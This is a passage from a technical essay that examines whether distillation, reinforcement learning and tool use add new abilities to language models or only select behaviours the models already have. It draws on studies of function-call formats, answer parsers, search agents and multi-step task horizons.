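A teacher that differs too much from its student can still be useful if the student first trains on the teacher's answers. Li, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7B base model on 200,000 answers from a 4B teacher and then switched to on-policy distillation. This consistently outperformed on-policy distillation alone. Hong and colleagues found that after enough of this initial training, the on-policy stage raised pass@k for k up to 32, even when the initial training had barely improved accuracy.

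Training on the teacher's answers probably makes improbable tokens common enough to appear in the student's own outputs, and on-policy distillation can then strengthen them. If so, a study that measures only the on-policy stage will find selection among behaviors the student already has, because the earlier training has already added whatever was new.

Very long answers cause a separate problem, because the teacher's feedback on the later tokens is probably of little use. When Li, Zuo and colleagues let a teacher take over a student's answer after 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points, because the student had by then gone so far off track that the teacher could rarely correct the answer.

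### Distillation between rival laboratories

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) uses more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents to describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. Reuters notes that the practice could weaken American controls on advanced chip sales, because it lets Chinese developers build on abilities that their rivals have already paid for.

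Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. They mostly do this by building products on open Chinese models, which is not distillation.

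Even if the US official is right, we would not know whether distillation adds abilities. A Chinese laboratory with a good base model might have reached the same level by reinforcement learning alone, in which case training on answers from American models saved it time and computing power. Or its models might have gained abilities from those answers that reinforcement learning would not have produced. The gap between Chinese and American models would narrow either way, and these companies also changed their pretraining, their algorithms and much else over the same period.

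### Could the teacher's answers be only a pointer?

Distillation can teach a student new facts, and the selection account can't explain this by saying that the teacher's answers merely point to a mode the student already has. Suppose the teacher's answers contain an invented 12-digit serial number. The student initially has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing it, but after enough fine-tuning it can recite the number every time. If the student already had a mode that reliably produced the number, with a weight of even one in a million, its initial chance would have been about a million times higher. The strongest version of the account, which sets the same limit on distillation as on reinforcement learning, is therefore false as a claim about everything a model can produce.

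Distillation could still improve reasoning by selecting a mode the base model already has. Selecting a mode with weight w takes only log₂(1/w) bits, which is under 7 bits for a weight of 1 per cent and about 20 for one in a million. A thousand worked solutions contain far more information than that, so if they only select a mode, most of the gain should come early, as it did with the explanations in Cetin and colleagues' experiment. This account also fits on-policy distillation, at least when the student and teacher share their most probable tokens.

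Selection of an existing mode explains the R1-distilled models less well. Their lead over the base model persisted at hundreds of attempts, by which point a mode common enough to select should have shown up in the base model. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions under a 1.5B model. It was between 1.5 and 1.7 on competition problems that the model had solved at least once but its reinforcement learning version had not, and between 6.0 and 8.8 on problems that neither had solved. The solutions to the unsolved problems may have contained steps that the 1.5B model lacked, although harder problems may simply have less predictable solutions.

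A better test would keep the teacher, the number of answers and their length the same, and vary only the content. It would use a technique that the starting model almost never uses correctly, even when given every earlier step of the solution. One group of students would train on answers that use the technique, and another on equally good answers that do not. Both groups would then try new problems that require it, with thousands of samples per problem. If training on the answers only makes the students use a better mode they already had, the two groups should improve about equally. If the first group learns to solve the problems and the second does not, the technique came from the teacher.

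## New output formats and function-call syntax

An assistant that looks up the weather has to send a request that another program can read, often in a syntax its developer chose after pretraining ended. Its base model would almost never write such a request. At face value, every model that learns to do this is a counterexample to the version of the selection account in which every mode has a weight of at least 1 per cent, but it may not be an important one, because much of the change can be in how the model presents an answer it could already give.

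### Templates and control tokens

A language model receives a whole conversation as one string of tokens. A chat template builds this string by wrapping each message in markers that show who wrote it and where it ends, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The model ends its own answer by writing an end marker. Templates vary between models; *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) shows a Llama 3.1 template that includes a knowledge cut-off date and a Qwen3 template that includes an empty block for reasoning.

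Many of these markers are control tokens, which are single vocabulary entries that ordinary text does not normally contain. A model represents each input token by a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts when the token appears. If a control token never appears in pretraining, its input vector stays random. Pretraining also normally makes the model less likely to output the token, since it is never the correct next token.

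The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how two coding models learned such tokens. The markers for reasoning and tool calls kept their random vectors until mid-training. The smaller model then learned them without trouble, but they made training unstable in the larger one. For the larger model, the developers instead started each marker at the average of the vectors for the ordinary word pieces that spell its name. They then spent 100 steps training only the layers that read and write tokens. Of the methods they tried, this gave the fewest badly formed tool calls from the start of training.

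Some base models' training data already includes these markers. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found signs of training in several control tokens that should have had none, probably because code repositories and guides to language models contain them as text.

### One function call

Suppose a prompt describes a function called get_weather, which takes a city and a unit (C or F), and the user asks for the temperature in Oslo in Fahrenheit. The table splits a correct JSON reply into rows of one or a few tokens. The last column is a rough guess at how likely a base model would be to write each row, given the prompt and the rows above.

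| Output | Source | Likely for a base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening tool-call marker | Developer's convention | Almost never |
| `{"name": "` | Developer's convention | Unlikely |
| `get_weather` | Copied from the prompt | Likely |
| `", "arguments": {` | Developer's convention | Unlikely |
| `"city": "` | Copied from the prompt | Likely |
| `Oslo` | Copied from the question | Likely |
| `", "unit": "` | Copied from the prompt | Likely |
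| `F` | Inferred from "Fahrenheit" | Likely |
| `"}}` | JSON grammar | Likely |
| Closing tool-call marker | Developer's convention | Almost never |
| End-of-turn marker | Developer's convention | Almost never |

If the base model gives each of the three markers a probability of one in a million, and the rest of the call a probability of 0.3, it will write the whole call with a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. If an experimenter inserts the markers, the probability rises to 0.3. The call is improbable because of the markers, not because of the parts that require understanding the request, such as choosing the function and filling in the city and unit.

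Ordinary software supplies some of the format. When a user switches reasoning on, Laguna's template inserts the opening reasoning marker. A sampler can also guarantee JSON that matches a given schema (the required fields and their value types) by blocking every token that would violate it. This needs no training, but it can lower accuracy. He et al. saw scores on their data-structure tasks fall when they required JSON, and attributed the drop to the extra burden of formatting.

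### A large gain with little new ability

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write an automatic score as

score = q · u

where q is the share of answers that the scoring program can read and u is the share of those that are correct. If training raises q from one in a million to 0.99, and u from 0.60 to 0.65, the score rises about a millionfold, although the answers themselves are only slightly better.

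A milder version of this appeared on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The prompt asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to put its final answer after four hash signs. With a parser that required the hash signs, the model scored 11.1 per cent before reinforcement learning and 75.4 per cent afterwards. When the parser instead took the last number in any output that had no readable answer after hash signs, the same outputs scored 70.7 per cent before and 75.4 per cent afterwards, reducing the gain from 64 points to less than 5. Human judges who checked a sample estimated the improvement at 2 to 5 points, with a very wide margin of error.

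On simple arithmetic, the strict score rose from 1.0 to 98.8 per cent with training, but the score under a more flexible parser rose only from 98.4 to 98.8 per cent, because the model could already do the sums. Another small model, SmolLM2, improved by 10 points under the flexible parser, so reinforcement learning sometimes improved the answers as well as the format.

Much of the apparent gain did not require training. Rewording the GSM8K prompt raised the starting model's strict score from 11.1 to 54.4 per cent, and including one worked example raised it to 55.5.

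### Rewards for format alone

If format accounts for much of a gain, a reward for format alone should reproduce much of it. The 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for using the right format, whether or not the answer was correct. According to a 2025 essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, the paper reported gains on MATH-500 of 16.4 points with this reward and 28.8 points with a reward for correct answers. However, the format reward may have done more than make answers readable. Models may have learned from pretraining data that a boxed answer usually follows a careful solution, in which case rewarding boxed answers would also favor careful solutions.

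Chang and colleagues tried the reverse, rewarding correct answers without requiring the hash signs, and the average gain in the strict score fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points. They also trained and tested the model with boxed answers, which it already tended to write, and it gained only 6.9 points, compared with 69.1 with hash signs. SmolLM2 used neither format reliably at first and gained about 30 points with each.

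*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined what changed inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a model's internal activity into often interpretable features. A short run of reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for arithmetic operators, step breaks and mathematical delimiters. Artificially adding these features to the starting model raised its strict score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, slightly above the trained model's 17.5. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less.

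A further 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy, measured regardless of format, from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. About 86 per cent of the feature strengthening had happened in the first 50 steps, so a short run can make it seem that reinforcement learning teaches only format.

### Corrected baselines

A base model's answer can be hard to score even when its format is readable. *Position* (2025) gives the example of a base model that writes a wrong option and then explains why it is wrong, as a textbook might. A program that reads only the first letter will record a mistake, even though the explanation suggests the model could recognize the option as wrong.

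Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting models than official or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's score in those other evaluations. *Spurious Rewards* reported one of the low starting scores, about 49 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while several other evaluations put the model at about 64. Measured from the higher figure, the gain from the format reward almost disappears, and the gain from rewarding correct answers falls to about 14 points. But Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not re-evaluate the trained models, which might also have scored higher under a better evaluation.

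*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring the same outputs twice. It compared four pairs of 7B models, each with a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with parsers copied from public code, but only 4.0 points with a parser that accepted an answer either in a box or in plain text. By this measure, format accounted for 82 per cent of the apparent gain. The share was 77 per cent when other language models read the answers instead.

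The choice of parser can reverse the result. When different public parsers scored the same two models' outputs on one set of 500 science questions, the measured change ranged from a gain of 30.6 points to a loss of 1.8.

In a 32B pair trained with a different recipe, however, format accounted for only about 2 per cent of the improvement. The format effect was also close to zero on MATH-500 and GSM8K with parsers that read only boxed answers, because the base models in Lyu's comparison already boxed nearly all their readable answers on those benchmarks.

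### Formats with rules to learn

A single example can show a model where to put its answer, but a few sample programs do not teach it a programming language. Agashe and colleagues found that, without training, sample programs in the prompt barely helped models write Q, a database language. The invented language that Sun and colleagues used in DELTA posed a similar problem. In both cases the syntax is part of the skill, because the model has to apply its rules to new programs.

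Training on a narrow set of examples can also teach a model the wrong rule. Chang and colleagues trained a 7B model on GSM8K, where the answers are whole numbers, to put its answers after hash signs. They tested it on MATH-500, where 180 of the 500 answers are negative numbers, fractions or other expressions. On those 180 problems, correct answers after the hash signs fell from 87 to 13. In one case the model correctly worked out −50 and put it in a box, but wrote 50 after the hash signs. It had apparently learned that only digits belong there.

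### Calls to unfamiliar functions

Function calls fall between these two cases. The syntax stays the same, but each prompt can describe new functions with their own fields and permitted values. To call a new function correctly, a model must have learned to read descriptions, because calls memorised from training won't work.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of how well models call functions in response to requests. For many questions, BFCL checks the structure of a call without running it, which makes it practical to test thousands of functions.

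In October 2026, LLM Reference's *BFCL* page listed 56 model variants with overall scores from 7.2 to 77.5. These scores are a poor measure of single calls, because the current version gives 70 per cent of the weight to agentic tasks and multi-turn conversations. The other 30 per cent covers ordinary calls and recognising when no function fits, so the leader must have earned at least 47.5 points on the agentic and multi-turn tasks. The ranking also does not show what training added, because it does not compare each model with its own starting point.

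He and colleagues used tasks from the leaderboard in a small training experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training on requests that needed one call did not carry over well to requests that needed several calls at once, but training on requests that needed several calls worked well for both. Missing syntax probably explains little of this failure, because the model trained on single calls had practised the syntax too, although a reply with several calls has a slightly different layout. He and colleagues report no separate score for functions that were absent from training. Such a score would be better evidence of a general skill if it counted badly formed calls separately from calls with the wrong function or arguments.

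### Supplying the format before measuring coverage

Sampling more answers does not reliably remove the effect of format. Chang and colleagues drew 256 answers per GSM8K problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and after reinforcement learning. Coverage appeared clearly wider after training when they used a strict parser, with 49 problems solved only by the trained model and 5 solved only by the original. When they scored the same answers with a more flexible parser, those counts were 3 and 10, a difference small enough to be chance.

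Format changes can also make a model seem to have lost ability when it hasn't. Before training, a 7B model used hash signs as requested in 95 per cent of its answers. After training with boxed answers, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, usually because the model boxed its answer instead. A strict parser would count many of those answers as failures even when they were correct.

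Researchers should therefore supply the format before measuring coverage. For a function call, they can insert the markers, show the expected layout, and score the choice of function and arguments separately. They should give the trained model the same help, so that any remaining difference comes from something other than the format.

Examples in the prompt are an imperfect way to supply a format because they also affect how a model reasons. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, found that longer worked examples generally raised MATH-500 scores. But examples can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems, so the developers left them out there and sampled many answers instead. Some other base models did much worse without examples. It is safer to test a starting model with and without examples and use the better result as the baseline.

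## Using tools over several turns

Tools can give a model information it could not have produced on its own, such as a paragraph from a company's private files or the result of ten million calculations in a Python interpreter. The model then uses each result to choose its next action. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at this kind of work, and some researchers see this as a clear case of post-training adding abilities. Comparing a trained model with its starting model reveals little about the effect of training unless both have the same tools, because the starting model can also look things up with a search engine.

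*Search-R1* (2025), which trains language models to use a search engine, describes the usual loop. The model writes until it finishes a search query. A program runs the query and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there until it gives an answer or reaches its search limit. Only the final answer earns a reward. The training update skips the tokens that came from the search engine, since the model did not choose them. Including those tokens lowered a 7B model's average score on seven sets of questions from 43.1 to 34.3 per cent.

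The probability of a whole rollout therefore has two kinds of factor:

P(rollout | x) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is everything in the text so far, aₜ is what the model writes next, and oₜ is the tool's reply. Training changes the model's policy π but not E, the distribution of the tool's replies. If both models have the same tool, E cancels when we divide the trained model's probability for a rollout by the starting model's, so the ratio reflects only the change in the model's choices. If only the trained model has the tool, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of having the tool.

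### A second search and a second attempt

Suppose someone asks which town the director of an obscure film was born in, and the model has never heard of the film. It searches for the title and learns the director's name from the results. It then uses that name in a second search and finds the town.

Now suppose the model gets many attempts but only one search in each. Any attempt can find the director's name, but the next one starts again from the original question without it. The model can succeed only by guessing the name before it searches or guessing the town afterwards. If such a guess works once in 100,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is about 0.06 per cent. A single attempt with two searches that each work 80 per cent of the time succeeds 64 per cent of the time.

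This advantage comes from the second search. Any model that can copy a name from a result into a query benefits, even if it hasn't been trained to search.

### Code and the token budget

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make a formal argument of this kind about running code. They start with a function that assigns a random string of m bits to every input. A model that can call the function always gets the right string, while a model that can't has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about 10⁻⁷⁷ for 256 bits. So for any success rate one chooses as the practical minimum, there is a problem on which the model exceeds it with the tool and falls below it without.

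Most problems are not random, so a model could in principle work through them in words. Lin and Xu therefore add a token budget B that covers the prompt, the model's text and everything that passes to and from the tool. A strategy is feasible if the model gives a positive probability to some version of it that fits within B. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens. Checking them in words, at ten tokens each, takes 100 million tokens, far more than the limit of 16,384 in Lin and Xu's experiments. The text grows with the size of the problem while the program stays about the same length, so for any budget, some problems are so large that only the model with the tool can carry out the strategy.

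The argument assumes that the model can write the right program and that the program returns a short result. It accounts for tokens but not computing time. It also applies more to strategies than to answers, because a model without a tool may be able to reach the same answer another way. Such a model can't add up the numbers from 1 to ten million one by one, but it can multiply ten million by ten million and one and halve the result. Many competition problems mainly test whether the solver can find a shortcut like this.

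Lin and Xu also assume that a model with a tool can do everything it could do without one, because it can choose not to call the tool. This is true if any positive probability of success counts as being able to do a task. It may not hold if that probability has to reach a practical threshold, since just having a tool available can make a model perform worse.

More importantly for the selection account, the proof compares a model with a tool to the same model without it. The proof applies before training too, so it shows that tools extend what a model can do, but not that training does.

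The experiment in the same paper does not separate the effect of training from the effect of having Python. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and compared it with the original Qwen3-8B working in text alone. Each model had 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. The trained model alone solved 15.4 per cent of the problems and the original alone solved 1.8 per cent, a difference far too large to be chance. But Lin and Xu did not test the original model with Python, so some or even most of the gain may have been available without training.

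### Varying attempts and search rounds

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave the starting model and the trained ones the same search tool. They measured PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. It is estimated with the same formula as pass@k and equals ordinary pass@k when T = 0. Varying k and T separately shows how much models gain from more attempts and how much from longer ones.

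Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps and another by supervised fine-tuning on one model search per question. The 200 training questions came from HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Half were comparison questions, which require two facts that the model can look up in either order, and half were bridge questions, like the one about the film director. For each question, the search tool chose among ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The researchers then drew 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions of each kind, with up to five rounds of search, and 64 attempts at each of 100 mathematics problems without search.

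| Test questions | Starting model | Supervised | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (no search) | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do, specifically on tasks that require one search to build on another. Their numbers are too small to support this. On bridge questions, which are tasks of this kind, there were five gains and one loss. If training made no difference and each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model. Comparison questions also showed five gains and one loss, so there is no sign that the improvement is specific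 to bridge questions. Pooling both kinds gives ten gains and two losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 per cent of the time. This suggests a general improvement across both kinds of question rather than the specific one the paper claims.

The paper's confidence intervals do not help, because they come from resampling the attempts rather than the questions. That procedure treats a question the starting model failed 64 times as one it can never solve, although the model's true success rate on that question could be as high as 4.6 per cent.

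The difference between the two training methods is better supported. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the supervised model did not, while the supervised model solved one that the other did not. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. However, the supervised model was trained for only about 12 minutes, on one stock solution per question, while the reinforcement learning run took 55 hours.

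Two other results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion. With a single attempt at a bridge question, the starting model scored 36.3 per cent and the trained model 33.5, although training had rewarded success on single attempts. The starting model also solved 67 of the 100 bridge questions with only one search per attempt, so repeated attempts made up for the missing second search far more often than in the film example. Each search chooses from ten paragraphs, so a query can find the second paragraph without containing the right name, and the model may also know or guess the missing fact. Allowing a second search let each model solve nine more questions.

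Zhai and colleagues' own analysis supports selection. Both models stopped improving much after two rounds of search, so training had not taught longer chains. On the five newly solved bridge questions, the starting model had usually found the right first paragraph, then reworded its first query or picked out the wrong name. The trained model copied the right name directly. They describe this as reweighting strategies that the starting model already had. But they define expansion as solving a question that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. Reweighting cannot do that, because it leaves a strategy with zero probability at zero.

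### Two attempts against sixteen

*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, describes a much larger improvement, again with the same search tool before and after training. The researchers trained the open model GLM 4.5 Air to write reports from a collection of 27 million biomedical abstracts. Its average score rose from 66.0 to 85.0 after three rounds of reinforcement learning. On average, the better of two reports from the trained model scored higher than the best of sixteen from the starting model. The researchers take this as evidence that training went beyond sharpening what the model could already do.

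The score is the share of expected facts that a report covers, averaged over 65 questions. It can therefore rise when reports go from covering five of seven facts to covering six, even if no question goes from unsolved to solved. Sixteen attempts are also very few, since the starting models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds to match the trained models.

A second result in *KARL* does count solved questions. The researchers trained another version of the model to identify a person or thing from clues scattered across web documents. GLM 4.5 Air, the starting model, had failed some of the training questions in all sixteen attempts. The researchers left these questions out of training, but the trained version solved 37.2 per cent of them at least once in sixteen attempts. Practice on other questions therefore probably helped, but the result does not show that the starting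 model was unable to solve the failed questions. Sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17 per cent. A model that solves a question 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of failing all sixteen attempts, and then a 56 per cent chance of at least one success in the next sixteen. *KARL* does not include a second set of attempts by the starting model, which would show how many of the failed questions it solves by luck.

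Some of the failures may also have occurred simply because GLM 4.5 Air ran out of steps. It often used all 200 permitted steps without reaching an answer, and one round of training eliminated this problem.

*KARL* uses a regularised training objective whose optimum multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. If every round reached its optimum with the same rewards, three rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(3r/β), as would a single round with a third of the penalty. Real training only approximates this, and the model may change in ways the formula does not describe. Still, because the objective's optimum is a reweighting, the method is an odd choice of evidence that reweighting cannot explain the gains.

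### How much the tool adds by itself

A trained agent can do better than a model without tools because it has the tool, has learned when to call it, or makes better use of what it returns. The starting model gets the first advantage in full once it is connected to the tool. Two experiments include enough comparisons to estimate the size of this first advantage. *Search-R1* used written questions, while *MMSearch-R1* (2025) used questions about pictures, such as who designed the aircraft in a photograph, and allowed searches by image and text. The table gives average accuracy for 7B models in per cent.

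| Model and tool | Written questions | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no search | 18.1 | 21.9 |
| Starting model, decides when to search | 20.6 | – |
| Starting model, fixed searches | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| RL without search | 27.6 | – |
| RL with search | 43.1 | 54.6 |

With fixed searches, a program decides when to search, so searching does not depend on the model. On the picture questions, fixed searches raised the starting model's score by 29.7 points, out of the 32.7 that separate the first row from the last. A reader who compared only those two rows would attribute to training a gain that came almost entirely from the search engine.

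Fixed searches account for about half of the difference on the written questions, but they work less well when one search must build on another. On Musique, a set of questions that require several linked facts, fixed retrieval raised accuracy from 3.1 to only 5.8 per cent, while reinforcement learning with search reached 19.6 per cent. A single retrieval based on the original question can't follow the links, so the gap between 5.8 and 19.6 per cent reflects both the additional searches and the training.

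Reinforcement learning without search also helped, although it gave the model no new source of facts. Part of that gain may come from better formatting, because an answer had to match the reference exactly. The starting model scored 18.1 per cent when it answered directly but only 10.6 per cent when it reasoned first, which suggests that its answers were not always in the expected form.

### Deciding when to call

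A model can know how to program and still not use a useful tool it has been given. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Python to Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length in text. Across 400 answers to hard mathematics problems, it averaged 0.00 Python calls per answer. Offering the tool still lowered its accuracy from 66.0 to 58.0 per cent and its pass@4 from 79 to 68. A related model without the long reasoning called Python 1.38 times per answer on average, and its accuracy fell by more, from 51.3 to 39.5 per cent.

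During supervised training on a stronger model's solutions, the number of tool calls rose quickly at first while accuracy fell, because the model was imitating tool use superficially, with repeated checks and aimless calculations. Accuracy improved only later, as more of the calls produced something useful. Training only on solutions that used tools also lowered the 4B version's reasoning score without tools from 54.3 to 34.1 per cent. It would write programs in its answer and then make up their output. Mixing in text-only solutions limited the loss to about five points.

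Calling tools more often does not necessarily improve a model's answers. Lin and Xu first tried adding a reward bonus for using Python earlier, but training collapsed. They then left the reward unchanged and gave correct answers a larger advantage the earlier they ran code. The model made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems did not change.

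Reinforcement learning can increase or decrease the number of tool calls. In *REDSearcher* (2026), it raised the average score of a search agent that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning from 47.4 to 51.3, and cut the average number of calls from 100.6 to 90.1. *MMSearch-R1* also searched about a third less than the fixed procedure, but only because its reward included a small penalty for searching and its training data included questions that needed no search. When either was removed, the model soon searched almost every time. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, that ordinary training led to more and more unnecessary calls. They had the model attempt questions both with and without the tool during training, which cut calls by 18 per cent and slightly improved accuracy.

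Starting models are therefore often bad at calling a tool at the right time, and the fixed searches show that a few lines of ordinary software can partly do this for them. Most of this fits the selection account. A model that already writes good Python but rarely calls the interpreter needs to call it more often, although such calls can be so rare at first that a teacher has to demonstrate them.

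### Making use of the replies

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested each checkpoint of a training run with and without its tool, which lets a model crop and enlarge part of an image. The gain in accuracy with the tool then splits exactly into two parts:

gain with tool = gain without tool + change in the tool's benefit

Suppose accuracy rises from 58 to 71 per cent with the tool and from 60 to 70 per cent without it. Then 10 of the 13 points gained with the tool are general improvement. The other 3 come from the change in the tool's effect, which went from lowering accuracy by 2 points to raising it by 1.

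Ma and colleagues also counted how often using the tool corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a right one wrong. They trained two models, one of which had used this tool in earlier training, and tested them on six benchmarks. Most of the improvement from training also appeared when the models didn't use the tool. After training, using the tool was less likely to make right answers wrong, but training did little to help it correct wrong ones.

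Zhai and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. On comparison questions, raising the limit from two rounds of search to five reduced the starting model's single-attempt accuracy from 31.6 to 18.6 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the same change reduced accuracy only from 29.9 to 27.8 per cent, so training removed most of the harm from allowing extra rounds.

These findings may not apply to other tools, because enlarging an image reveals only what is already in the picture, while a search can add new information. The split also doesn't show what caused the improvement without the tool. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with and without image tools, using the same starting model and data. The model with tools learned faster and peaked at 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the model without them, but then declined while the other kept improving. The researchers suspect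 that the model with tools had learned to do part of the tools' work itself. If so, some of what Ma and colleagues count as general improvement may have come from practice with the tool.

*KARL* has the best evidence that training improves the use of search results. For 87 of the questions with scattered clues, the starting model and both trained versions always found every document they needed. The share of these attempts answered correctly rose from 53 per cent for the starting model to 64 per cent after one round of training and 71 per cent after two. The average number of searches fell from 91 to 52 and then 32, mostly because the trained versions stopped searching once they had what they needed.

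The agent also has to take notes. When its history grows too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers let one model do the searching and another write the summaries:

| Model that searches | Summaries by starting model | Summaries by trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% | 54% |
| Trained model | 46% | 57% |

Replacing only the model that wrote the summaries raised accuracy by 10 points, while replacing only the model that searched raised it by 2. Most of the apparent improvement in searching therefore came from better summaries. GLM 4.5 Air could already summarise a document, and it already answered correctly about half the time once it had the right documents. Making its better summaries more frequent could produce a gain this large, so the gain, though useful, does not seriously challenge the selection account.

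## Answers and tasks longer than those seen in training

Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for three different abilities: reading longer inputs than any in training, writing longer outputs, and taking more steps that depend on one another. For example, finding one sentence in a book involves a long input but very few steps, and a list of a thousand animal names is a long output in which each name hardly depends on the others. The term is also often applied to results such as a search agent that summarises its own notes and can keep working after its history has grown too long to read at once.

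The number of dependent steps matters most for the selection account. A model may fail on a long input only because it has never had to track positions in so much text, and its outputs may be short because it tends to stop early. But when each step depends on earlier ones, making each step more reliable can let the trained model often finish a task that the starting model almost never finishes, as in the earlier twenty-step example.

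### From steps to horizons

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. It finishes n steps with probability pⁿ, so it has an even chance of finishing a task with

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. At p = 0.99 this horizon is 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it is 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point. On a task with 1,000 steps, however, success would rise from about one in 23,000 to 37 per cent. That is far more than the hundredfold gain possible from reweighting modes that each have a weight of at least 1 per cent.

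Real errors are not independent, though. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each task six times. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, only about 3 per cent of tasks would have six identical results. GPT-5 seems to have failed mostly because some tasks contained something it couldn't do, and less because small risks of error added up.

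Models can also detect and repair mistakes. If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and its horizon is again 693 steps. But steps may become less reliable as a task goes on, because the model has more intermediate results to keep track of. The formula then overestimates the horizon.

### Chains of school problems

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained GSM8K problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next. In one chain, a babysitter who charges $12 an hour earns $10 for 50 minutes. In the second problem, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and a girl who has half the money and receives $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents still needs $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that someone writes to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year.

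Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8 per cent of single problems but only 35.1 per cent of pairs. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5 per cent of pairs. Motwani and colleagues trained it on single problems, then pairs, and so on up to chains of five, with 200 reinforcement learning steps at each length and a reward only for the final answer. They compared this curriculum with equal amounts of training on other mixtures of lengths. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

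| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems made the model better at them but barely helped with chains, so carrying a result forward seems to be a separate skill. The curriculum improved that skill. The model's accuracy on pairs was 51 per cent of what it would be if errors on the two problems were independent before training, and 79 per cent afterwards.

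The other schedules may have been poor baselines. Training on a mixture of lengths left the model much worse at pairs than no training at all, which is odd, especially since Prakash and Buvanesh found that a mixture of difficulties worked well on their networks. A lack of rewards also can't fully explain why the model learned so little from training on chains of five. At a success rate of 3.6 per cent, about a quarter of groups of eight answers would contain at least one correct answer if all the chains were equally hard.

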